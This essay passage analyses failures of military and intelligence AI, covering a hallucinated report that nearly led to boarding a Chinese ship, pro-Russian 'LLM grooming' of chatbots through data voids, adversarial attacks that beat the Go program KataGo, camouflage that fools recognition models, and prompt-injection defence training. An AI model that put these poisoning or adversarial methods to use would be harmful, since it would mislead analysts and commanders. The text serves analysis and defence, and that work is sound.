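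CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going, and that neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered its request for comment. Three senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate both this incident and a strike at Minab in Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly used outdated geographical data. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* cautions that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

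An attacker who wanted to provoke such a boarding would have to get a false claim past the same people. The analyst and the commanders who began to act on this claim did not catch it, even though nobody had designed it to be convincing. A carefully planted claim would presumably have got past them at least as easily.

The last check, going back to the underlying intelligence, exposes a hallucination because the evidence does not support the conclusion. If an attacker had planted a false manifest, however, the evidence would have supported the conclusion. Officials would then have had to ask where the manifest came from and whether it matched something the attacker could not easily alter, such as a photograph of the ship being loaded. The attacker's false story would also have had to fit the signals intelligence, which is much harder to plant than a web page.

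The case does not show how often such errors occur. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. Press reports miss most of the errors that analysts catch at their desks and all of those that nobody catches.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

The evidence is better for a deliberate attempt to spread falsehoods, though it concerns public chatbots. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. It published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Some researchers therefore suspect that the network writes mainly for AI systems, a tactic they call LLM (large language model) grooming.

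NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the March 2025 audit, reports that the chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their responses.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots supported false claims much less often than NewsGuard had reported. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each from Britain and from Switzerland, and collected 416 responses. Five per cent supported a false claim. Eight per cent cited a Pravda site, and 1 per cent used one to support disinformation. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it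 as disinformation.

The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. Ten narrow prompts, five from NewsGuard and five written to match details in Pravda stories, produced all 34 responses that cited a Pravda site, about 11 per cent of the 320 responses to those prompts. The other three prompts concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and none of the 96 responses to them cited the network.

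Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, rather than successful grooming, explain the citations. Their results support the view that the chatbots' answers came mostly from web search, but they do not rule out manipulation. Someone can manipulate an answer without changing the model by filling a void with false stories for a chatbot's search to find. Testing the models on the same questions with web search switched off would help separate the effects of training from those of search.

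The team also says that ordinary users are unlikely to see such material, because it appears only when someone asks a highly specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Intelligence analysts, however, routinely ask such questions. Even an answer that does not endorse a false claim can mislead them. In about a third of the 30 responses that cited Pravda without supporting disinformation, the chatbot cited the site among "conflicting reports", which can make a fabricated claim seem like an open question.

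*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a test in which the research organisation ISD asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in each of five languages. Sources attributed to the Russian state appeared in 18 per cent of the 300 responses, but only two links led to the Pravda network. State-attributed sources appeared in 11 per cent of responses to neutral questions, 18 per cent for slanted questions and 24 per cent for questions that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. With about 100 responses to each type of question, the difference between 11 and 18 per cent could be due to chance, but the difference between 11 and 24 per cent probably is not. An analyst who suspects a ship and asks for proof may therefore get worse sources than one who asks what the ship is carrying.

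Blocking known propaganda sites gives only partial protection. The developers of the language model TildeOpen removed the Pravda network and other sanctioned domains from their training data. But a blocklist misses text that other sites have copied. In ISD's test, ChatGPT cited an article from the Russian state outlet RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. The article appeared beside verified sources in answers to Italian, Spanish and German questions.

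### Ten reports or one

Reposting also creates false corroboration, in which copies of a claim appear to confirm it. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the Pravda sites produce no original content and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Lawfare describes how AI systems can reinforce a false story once it has spread across enough fringe outlets.

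An invented example shows how large the error can be. Before reading any reports, an analyst thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components, which means odds of 1 to 99. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so it triples the odds. After n independent reports,

odds = 3ⁿ / 99

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

If a claim starts at odds of 1 to 99 and each independent report triples them, ten independent reports multiply the odds by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, to about 596 to 1, a probability of 99.8 per cent. If all ten copy a single original, the odds triple only once, to 3 to 99, and the probability is 2.9 per cent. Four independent origins would raise it to 45 per cent and five to 71 per cent, so the analyst needs to know how many origins there are before deciding what to believe.

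Ten matching reports are a reason to suspect copying. In the same example, suppose that each of ten outlets, working independently, would publish the claim with a probability of 0.3 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Even if the claim were true, all ten would publish it independently only about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). If there is even a 1 per cent chance that nine of the outlets repeat whatever the tenth prints, copying is a far more likely explanation for the agreement than independent reporting, and the probability of nuclear cargo is again 2.9 per cent.

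An opponent can make even the original report worthless. Its value as evidence depends on the ratio

P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

If the opponent would publish the report whether or not the ship was carrying anything, the ratio is 1, and the analyst should stay at 1 per cent.

When a language model condenses ten passages into a phrase such as "several reports indicate", it can hide the fact that they came from one source. Software can group passages with nearly identical wording, but paraphrase and translation make copies harder to match. It is more reliable to ask who could have seen the reported cargo. Different types of intelligence can also share an origin. For example, an intercepted call in which two officials discuss a rumour they read online adds little evidence that the rumour is true.

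News coverage of the Chinese ship has the same structure. Schuler, TechRadar, Hindustan Times and The Straits Times all relayed CNN's account, so their reports don't confirm it. CNN's four sources are better evidence than these retellings, but some of them may have learned of the episode from the same internal briefing.

### Whether human review catches the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because a machine gave it. For example, a commander who ignores every AI warning after one false alarm will also ignore accurate warnings.

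Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect automation bias to be especially dangerous when events move quickly and software merges several steps of analysis into one recommendation. They add that people are more likely to accept answers that match their expectations, and that repeated reliance on AI may erode the skills needed to check it. These mechanisms are plausible, but the memo gives no error rates.

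The ship case adds only the impressions of people who spoke to CNN. Some intelligence officials said that AI had put pressure on analysts to produce and share information faster. Several sources thought that young analysts, who are used to these tools, were more likely to trust them without questioning them enough. These impressions don't show whether young analysts make more mistakes per report or just use the tools more often.

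A useful experiment would give reviewers a mix of sound and false reports under short and long deadlines, then count both the false reports they accepted and the sound ones they rejected. If the experiment counted only accepted false reports, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Reviewers who reject fewer sound reports may also accept more false ones, as another invented example shows. Of 1,000 AI-assisted reports, 20 are false. Careful reviewers reject 60 per cent of the false reports and 5 per cent of the sound ones, which is 12 false reports and 49 sound ones. About four out of five of their rejections are therefore wrong, and their commander may well press them to reject fewer reports. If they then reject only 20 per cent of the false reports and 1 per cent of the sound ones, complaints about delays will fall, but 16 false reports will get through instead of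 eight.

Time limits the number of checks as well as their quality. If tracing a report's sources takes half an hour, one reviewer can check 16 reports in an eight-hour shift. If AI lets the analysts write 80 in that time, four out of five go unchecked, and the choice of which 16 to check may matter more than the reviewer's skill. Reports that could lead to armed action are the obvious ones to check. In the ship case, the closer look came late, shortly before the boarding, but still in time.

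Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. Additional reviewers will help less if they all read the same finished document, because the same error can mislead all of them. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the error about the ship, while other accounts mention only officials. If experience made the difference, other units would need more experienced reviewers. If the officials caught the error simply because they opened the underlying intelligence, requiring someone to do so before any armed operation might have stopped the report much earlier.

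Asking a chatbot the same question again is a weak check on its answer. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their prompts, ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok changed their verdict on the false claim in 3–4 per cent of comparisons, and Gemini in 17 per cent. A changed answer is a useful warning, but if the search finds the same planted document every time, the chatbot can keep giving the same false answer.

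Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping logs and the model's written reasoning in human-readable form, which would give reviewers more evidence to check. The saved question and retrieved passages are probably more dependable than the written reasoning, which may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn chatbots when a query falls into a data void. An intelligence report could carry a similar warning, for example that its conclusion rests on two passages from one website. Schuler reports that US military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so for now a commander's chance of seeing such a warning would depend on which office wrote the report.

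## Why a tested system fails when the threat changes

A recognition model's error rate is hard to check because it depends on what the enemy puts in front of the camera. A model can pass its tests and fail a few months later even if nobody has changed its parameters or tampered with its data. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to train and test the model and the data it receives in use. The shift can introduce new objects or just change how often familiar ones appear.

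### New ground, new equipment and new behaviour

Models from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, performed worse when they were used in new places. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme, the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also struggled with snow in Ukraine. The technology site AIChief says US forces collected new satellite images of Russian equipment and retrained the models, which significantly improved their accuracy, but it gives no figures.

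A new enemy vehicle is also difficult because hardly any pictures of it may exist. Manson's reviewer writes that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images. Defense One's 2021 report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* notes that pictures of pedestrians are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. Researchers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images, but if nobody has photographed a weapon, the people creating the images can show only what they know or guess about it.

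Damage can also make a familiar vehicle hard to recognize. Maven's models had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Missing a wreck is an error when an analyst is counting losses, but not when a gunner is choosing targets.

People also change their behaviour because they know a model is monitoring them. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues describe an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file. They also report that in mid-2022, Russian forces responded to Ukrainian drones with new camouflage and decoys, which caused errors in the drones' recognition software. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteer engineers retrained the model on new pictures and sent out a patch within days.

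### A falling score with an unchanged model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector finds 95 per cent of familiar vehicles and 40 per cent of vehicles that the enemy has altered with branches or netting. If a is the altered share of all the vehicles, the detector finds

D = 0.95 × (1 − a) + 0.40 × a = 0.95 − 0.55a

When the altered share is 5 per cent, overall detection is 92 per cent. If the altered share rises to 60 per cent, detection falls to 62 per cent, even though the model has not changed. Engineers who repeated the original test would still get 92 per cent.

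Reporting the two rates separately would be more useful than reporting only the average, because a commander could recalculate the average for a new value of *a*. But the test would measure the lower rate imprecisely. If 5 per cent of 1,000 test vehicles were altered, the rate would be based on only 50 vehicles. The 40 per cent figure would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which alone would make the forecast for the new mix uncertain by about eight points.

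The altered share can rise even if the enemy does nothing new. In the same example, suppose there are 95 familiar vehicles and 5 altered ones, and the defender destroys every vehicle the detector finds. About five familiar vehicles and three altered ones survive, so the altered share rises to 39 per cent and the detector would find 74 per cent of the survivors. Real battles are less orderly, and reinforcements would bring in more familiar vehicles. Still, a successful detector tends to leave behind the vehicles it is worst at finding, and the enemy can learn from those survivors what to copy.

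### The Ben-David bound

Some mathematical results limit how much worse a model can get in a new setting. The best known comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and applies to models that choose between two answers, such as "vehicle" and "no vehicle":

error in use ≤ error in testing + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how different the two settings are. Two models of the kind the engineers are using may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and ½d is the largest gap between those two disagreement rates for any such pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error in testing and error in use that any single model of that kind can achieve.

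The proof compares the fielded model with the best single model, h*. The fielded model's error in use is at most h*'s error in use plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in use than in testing. In testing, the models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their test errors. Adding these up gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in testing and in use.

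The divergence d can be estimated without labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell which of the two settings a picture came from, and calculate d from its error. If even a good classifier can hardly separate the pictures, the settings are similar for this purpose. Engineers can therefore get some warning from new pictures before anyone has labeled them.

In the vehicle example, the bound is correct but loose. We count only pictures that contain a vehicle, so every miss is an error, and we assume that one model could find all the vehicles in both settings, so λ is zero. The test error is about 8 per cent. When the altered share rises from 5 to 60 per cent, ½d can be as high as 55 per cent, so the bound allows an error of up to 63 per cent, while the true error is 38 per cent. If the enemy alters every vehicle, ½d can reach 95 per cent and the bound rises to 103 per cent,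 which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

½d reaches those high values only if two models agree on every familiar vehicle and disagree on every altered one. Large neural networks are flexible enough to make this likely. One might rely on the hull's shape and another on the wheels, and an ordinary test would not reveal the difference. When the bound is calculated from measured data, it also includes a term for the limited number of pictures, and this term grows with the models' flexibility. With a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of one million and a million pictures from each setting, that term alone is above 20, on a scale where 1 means every answer is wrong.

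The bound is least helpful when an opponent picks the new setting. Both d and λ depend on that setting, so the defender can't calculate them beforehand. Even a careful estimate from last month's pictures applies only to the enemy as it was then. An opponent also looks for the change that does the most damage, whereas a change in the weather may happen to leave d small.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that a small d is not enough either, because λ may still be large. For example, if an enemy starts to carry rockets in ordinary covered lorries, the pictures stay the same, but "civilian" is now sometimes the wrong label. No model can label both the old and the new cases correctly from those pictures alone.

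A target database can also go out of date. Air Force Times reports that the school at Minab, where a US missile killed at least 168 people in February 2026, had stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guards compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. CNN's sources said the coordinates came from outdated intelligence, and former military officials blamed people rather than AI.

### Cues that happen to work

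A model can learn an object's background instead of the object, as in the earlier example of cows on grass. Suppose that in a collection of pictures, 95 of 100 tanks stand on sand and 95 of 100 trucks stand on tarmac. A model that answered "tank" for sand and "truck" for tarmac would be right 95 per cent of the time. It would score about the same in a test on pictures from the same collection.

On grass, the background is no help to this model, and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Natural changes usually make an incidental cue useless in this way, but an opponent can make it misleading. An enemy who found out that the model relies on sand could drive the tanks onto roads and park the trucks on sand, and the model would then be wrong every time.

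The drop in the Philippines seems to have happened because the model relied on the background, since the most obvious difference was the colour behind the people. But light, clothing and camera angle may have changed too, and the published figures don't separate their effects. Testers can check whether a model relies on the background by pasting the same vehicle onto different backgrounds, or by covering the vehicle and leaving the background visible. If the "tank" score stays high when the tank is covered, the model was responding to something else.

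More varied training pictures make incidental cues less reliable, so training favours them less, but this variety doesn't protect against careless tuning afterwards. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn that a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate parts of Europe may do worse in tropical or East Asian ones. If engineers keep adjusting a model to improve its score on one test range, they can weaken abilities that the range doesn't measure. For example, they might replace a version that scores 90 per cent in Europe and 85 per cent in the tropics with one that scores 93 and 70, and record a three-point improvement because they tested only in Europe.

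### Confident wrong answers

The standard example of brittleness in a military model is a test that Defense One described in 2021. An experimental US Air Force program did well when its sensor viewed the scene at a slant and had only one surface-to-surface missile to find. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer.

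Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence, which was still 90 per cent. An operator who took that figure literally would expect about 10 wrong answers in every 100, when the actual number would be about 75. Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell from his account which change caused the errors. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", although Simpson was describing a test.

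A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the answers it scores at 0.9 are correct. Ordinary confidence scores have no built-in connection with how familiar a picture is. For a model with two classes and raw scores u and v, a common formula is

confidence in the first class = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − v)))

The confidence depends only on the difference between u and v. If a familiar picture has invented scores of 4.0 for "missile" and 1.8 for "truck", the difference is 2.2 and the confidence is 0.90. An unfamiliar picture might match both classes badly, with scores of 1.2 and −1.0, but the difference is still 2.2, so the confidence is also 0.90.

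Engineers can rescale a system's confidence scores to match how often it is right on a labelled set of pictures. This works for similar pictures, but a new sensor or a new kind of camouflage can make the scores unreliable again. Raising the score required to show a detection may not help, because wrong detections can score as high as correct ones.

A separate program could flag unfamiliar pictures and withhold the model's answer. This would have helped in the Air Force test, where no answer was better than a confident mistake. In combat, though, the enemy could make ordinary vehicles look strange enough to trigger the flag. The system would then stop giving answers about the vehicles the enemy wanted to hide, and a person would have to look at all of them.

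### Maven's accuracy, then and now

In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Air Force Times, citing the same figures, reports that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that Maven did worse elsewhere. Neither account gives the analysts' score in bad conditions. Fog makes identification harder for people too, so the 24-point gap may have been larger or smaller in those conditions.

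The overall figure of 60 per cent depends on the mix of test pictures, as in the vehicle example. If, hypothetically, Maven had scored 70 per cent in good conditions and 30 per cent in bad ones, it would have scored 60 per cent on a test with a quarter of its pictures from bad conditions, but 40 per cent on a test with three-quarters from bad conditions. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how a system will do in the next war.

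The 2024 accuracy figures are now dated, and engineers have had time to retrain the models. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, written after the start of the war with Iran, states that the platform's performance "has improved dramatically" since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. That assessment measured productivity and found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched one with more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. CSIS also credits the platform with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours against Iran, ten times what was possible before. Neither comparison measures how often the recognition models were right, and CSIS gives no newer accuracy figure.

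Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, looked for the benefits Maven's supporters claim and found no evidence that it had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A faster system lets a force carry out more strikes, so the rise in deaths alone does not show that the software was at fault. But anyone who claims that Maven has become more accurate should now publish separate figures for each kind of terrain and weather.

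A more recent but rough estimate comes from Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times for a 2026 article that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He is describing his experience, not a controlled trial, but his company makes such drones, so he has little reason to understate how well they work. He considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives against targets without camouflage, which is consistent with a model that finds familiar vehicles well and altered ones badly.

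The camouflage experiments by Stein and colleagues, described earlier, are better controlled and suggest the same conclusion, but they did not test what happens when the enemy responds to the retrained model. Researchers have studied that question most thoroughly in a board game.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a group of stones is removed when it has no empty point beside it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It searches possible continuations before each move, and a deeper search makes it stronger. An opponent can only place stones or pass, and so cannot dazzle a camera or corrupt data.

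Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but could not read its parameters. The first adversary they trained exploited the scoring rules. It created a position where passing looked safe to KataGo, and when KataGo passed, it passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

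The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule against early passing and trained a new adversary. It lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and captured the ring. The new adversary won 95.7 per cent of games against KataGo with the rule in place, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than any human. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

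KataGo's developer then trained later versions on examples of the ring attack, and they defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether this defence would hold against new adversaries (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network type caused the weakness. The table gives the main results.

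| Program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the defences | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples | Adjusted ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more examples | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
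| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision-transformer program | Adjusted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to take one back, but a rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring that changed its size and the stones inside it, and people could handle each version about as easily as the last. KataGo had learned in training to handle particular rings, but not the general idea that a beginner can learn.

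The defences gave some protection. After nine rounds, when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, it lost only 4 per cent of games to the newly trained attacker, and attackers generally needed more computing than before. But they still needed much less than the defender. The newly trained attacker took under 5 per cent of the computing used to train the KataGo version it beat, and the last attacker of the nine rounds took 26 per cent.

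Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo could learn to beat any fixed attack with little computing. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo against them. West and colleagues argue that the Marines would not have had the same success on later days if engineers had retrained the surveillance system overnight. That is probably true if the Marines had kept using somersaults and cardboard boxes, but they could have tried something else, and retraining on boxes may not help against a person under a blanket. Delays in updating a system give the enemy even more time to exploit each trick.

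A military opponent is worse off than a Go attacker because it can rarely practise against a copy of its target unless it captures one, whereas the Go adversaries could play any number of games against a copy of theirs. In most other ways, a Go program is easier to defend than a military system, because the rules are fixed, each player has few possible moves and the program can see the whole board.

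### Whether larger general-purpose models solve the problem

Developers can train a large general-purpose model on pictures from far more places than any army could photograph for itself. Such a model is more likely to have learned from images of snow, jungle and unusual viewing angles, so it should lose less accuracy when a force moves to a new country. Broader training data can make ½d in the bound smaller for ordinary changes, which should mean fewer failures like the one in the Philippines.

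The argument is weaker for secret equipment and deliberate deception, which public pictures rarely show. The image editors that Stein and colleagues used had this gap in their training data, and they drew multispectral camouflage badly. A larger model trained on the same kind of public pictures would have the same gap.

The Go results suggest that greater ability alone does not protect a system from attack. KataGo was already much better than any human, and more computing during play only partly protected it. When Wang and colleagues raised its search from 4,096 to ten million positions per move, the ring attack still won 72 per cent of games. Their attack also worked occasionally on programs it had not trained against. The original adversary beat the vision-transformer program in 2.5 per cent of games without adjustment. If many armed forces build on the same few general-purpose models,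 an enemy may be able to reuse much more of its work.

*GPT-Red* (2026) reports more encouraging results from language models, using training in which an attacking model and a defending model improve against each other. The defender's resistance to direct prompt injection rose fairly steadily on tests kept separate from the training. Training against an attacker that kept learning also gave faster progress and a better final result than training against a fixed one. These results show that defences can carry over to attacks outside the training set. They do not settle whether a new attacker, trained specifically against the finished defender, would find another weakness. Tseng and colleagues found the weakness they reported by training an attacker in this way.

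*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports a less hopeful result from small games, mostly versions of poker. An adversary removed some of the moves available to programs that had learned by self-play. In one family of games, choosing which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Longer training did not help the programs recover. But Go players do not have this adversary's power to remove moves, and the experiment used larger games, not larger models, so it provides little evidence about the effect of making models larger.

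Adding a language model to an existing system does not solve the recognition problem either. CSIS describes language models in Maven that look for patterns in thousands of detections made by specialised vision models. In the vehicle example, a detector that misses 38 of 100 vehicles passes on only 62. A language model might notice an unusual gap in a convoy and suggest another look, but it could also treat the gap as real and report a smaller convoy.

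A fair test of the larger models would give attackers the same budget against a small specialised detector and a large general-purpose one, let them train new attacks against each, and compare how much computing and how many attempts they needed. The test would have to include physical objects that the attackers designed after the defenders finished training, because both models might do well on older camouflage.

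## Strategic surprise and the slow updating of military technology

An opponent's new method does the most harm while the defender still relies on a system built for the old one. That period lasts until the defender notices the change, accepts that it is real, and gets a corrected system to the troops.

### Warnings and beliefs

A surprise attack can succeed even when the victim has plenty of information. Intelligence scholars call evidence of a coming attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading reports around it "noise." Before an attack, analysts have to find the signals among many reports that have innocent explanations, which is harder than recognizing them afterward, when their meaning is known.

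Even after an attack, people can disagree about whether the warning was clear enough. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone that US forces had failed to detect hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that soldiers had seen intelligence before the war that placed the site on an Iranian target list. A major who survived has told Congress that senior officers ignored warnings, while the Army's investigators concluded that commanders had made every effort to prevent deaths. The public accounts don't give the number of other sites on the list, so it is hard to judge how useful a warning it was before the attack, though it looks clear now. Nothing in the case suggests that AI was involved, but an automated warning would have raised the same question.

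Two commanders who reason correctly can draw different conclusions from the same warning if they began with different expectations of attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a report is five times as likely to appear before an attack as at other times. A commander who initially put the chance of attack at 20 per cent should raise it to 56 per cent after seeing the report, while one who started at 1 per cent should raise it only to 5 per cent. An opponent can therefore prepare a surprise by lowering the commander's expectation of attack beforehand, without hiding every signal.

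If troops respond to a warning by going on alert and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, or the alert may have persuaded the opponent to wait. The record shows a false alarm in both cases, and after several of them the commander has what looks like a good reason to ignore the next warning.

Surprise can also continue after a war has begun. *Are You REDy?*, an article on simulated opponents, cites the 2025 missile war between Iran and Israel. Iran found gaps in Israel's defences by trial and error, launching more advanced missiles from more places and changing the timing of its attacks. It fired fewer missiles as the war went on, but its success rate rose. Iran learned from real attacks, and no planner could have rehearsed every variation, so the article goes too far in blaming surprise on planners who model their opponents badly rather than on what the opponents do. Israel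 may also have been short of interceptors by then, which would have raised Iran's success rate without any new tactics.

### Models that learn the old assumptions

A model trained on an opponent's past behaviour can make a false expectation look like a measurement. Suppose an opponent holds a military exercise near a border every month, and engineers want to estimate the chance that the next one will turn into an attack. A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives

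chance of attack = (a + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of past exercises and a the number that became attacks. After eight peaceful exercises the estimate is 10 per cent, and after 98 it is 1 per cent. The opponent may have intended all along to attack under cover of the 99th. By rehearsing in public for eight years, it has lowered the estimate without breaking into a network or altering a single record.

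The formula assumes that every exercise is a draw from the same unchanging process, which is false when an opponent can choose when to attack. A human analyst can make the same mistake, but may also notice that field hospitals have moved up behind the troops this time. A model can use that fact only if engineers included field hospitals in its inputs.

Software that selects what analysts read can also prevent them from correcting its mistakes. For example, a system might rank 1,000 reports a day by their resemblance to the preparations for earlier attacks, while analysts have time to read only the top 50. If reports about an unfamiliar kind of preparation rank around 400th, nobody reads them or marks them as important. When engineers retrain the system on the analysts' marks, it learns to keep ranking such reports low.

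The analysts could guard against this by also reading ten reports a day, chosen at random from the other 950. Each low-ranked report would then have about a 1 per cent chance of being read. If the unfamiliar preparations produced 100 reports over several weeks, the analysts would have about a 65 per cent chance of reading at least one, though they would still have to understand what it meant.

Automation can also help, because a program can apply a simple rule, such as flagging every record that nobody has checked for a year, more consistently than a tired analyst can. The flag is useful only if people act on it, and apparently they did not before the US strike on a school in Iran.

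### Stale target data at Minab

The strike on the school at Minab on 28 February 2026 is a case of inertia, although it involved no known enemy deception. The US had not updated its record of the site, which had changed years earlier.

Most of what is known comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon investigation to reporters. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, investigators sent their findings to Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, in April. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the document had been all but complete for months and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the elections at the earliest. Outsiders therefore cannot yet check the officials' accounts against the evidence.

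The accounts agree that the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, although satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings there years before the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, explains that an intelligence analyst recorded some of these changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to that database.

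That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that MIDB's automated replacement is years behind schedule and that in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

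Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders then missed the error. If five reviewers each independently caught 80 per cent of errors, only about three errors in 10,000 would get past all of them, but these reviewers seem to have shared a wrong assumption about the site.

The reviewers were also short of time. According to The New Indian Express, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had to assess more than 1,000 possible targets within days. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency".

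Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed since the spring. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that early speculation about AI had been wrong. In May, Klare (2026) wrote in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that AI's role in the strike was still unclear. Bloomberg later reported, according to The Straits Times, that the causes investigators found included over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images.

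People seem to have relied too heavily on a check they thought the software was making. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind proposed targets.

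Both sides may be right, because Maven could have worked as Palantir designed it and still contributed to the error if staff skipped a check they believed it was doing. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the claim about ignored alerts, since staff who had read a warning about old intelligence did not need another from Maven. The alerts may have come from a different program, or there may have been so many that people stopped reading them. No published account shows that staff would have caught the error without Maven, and the 2019 note would have been just as hard to find.

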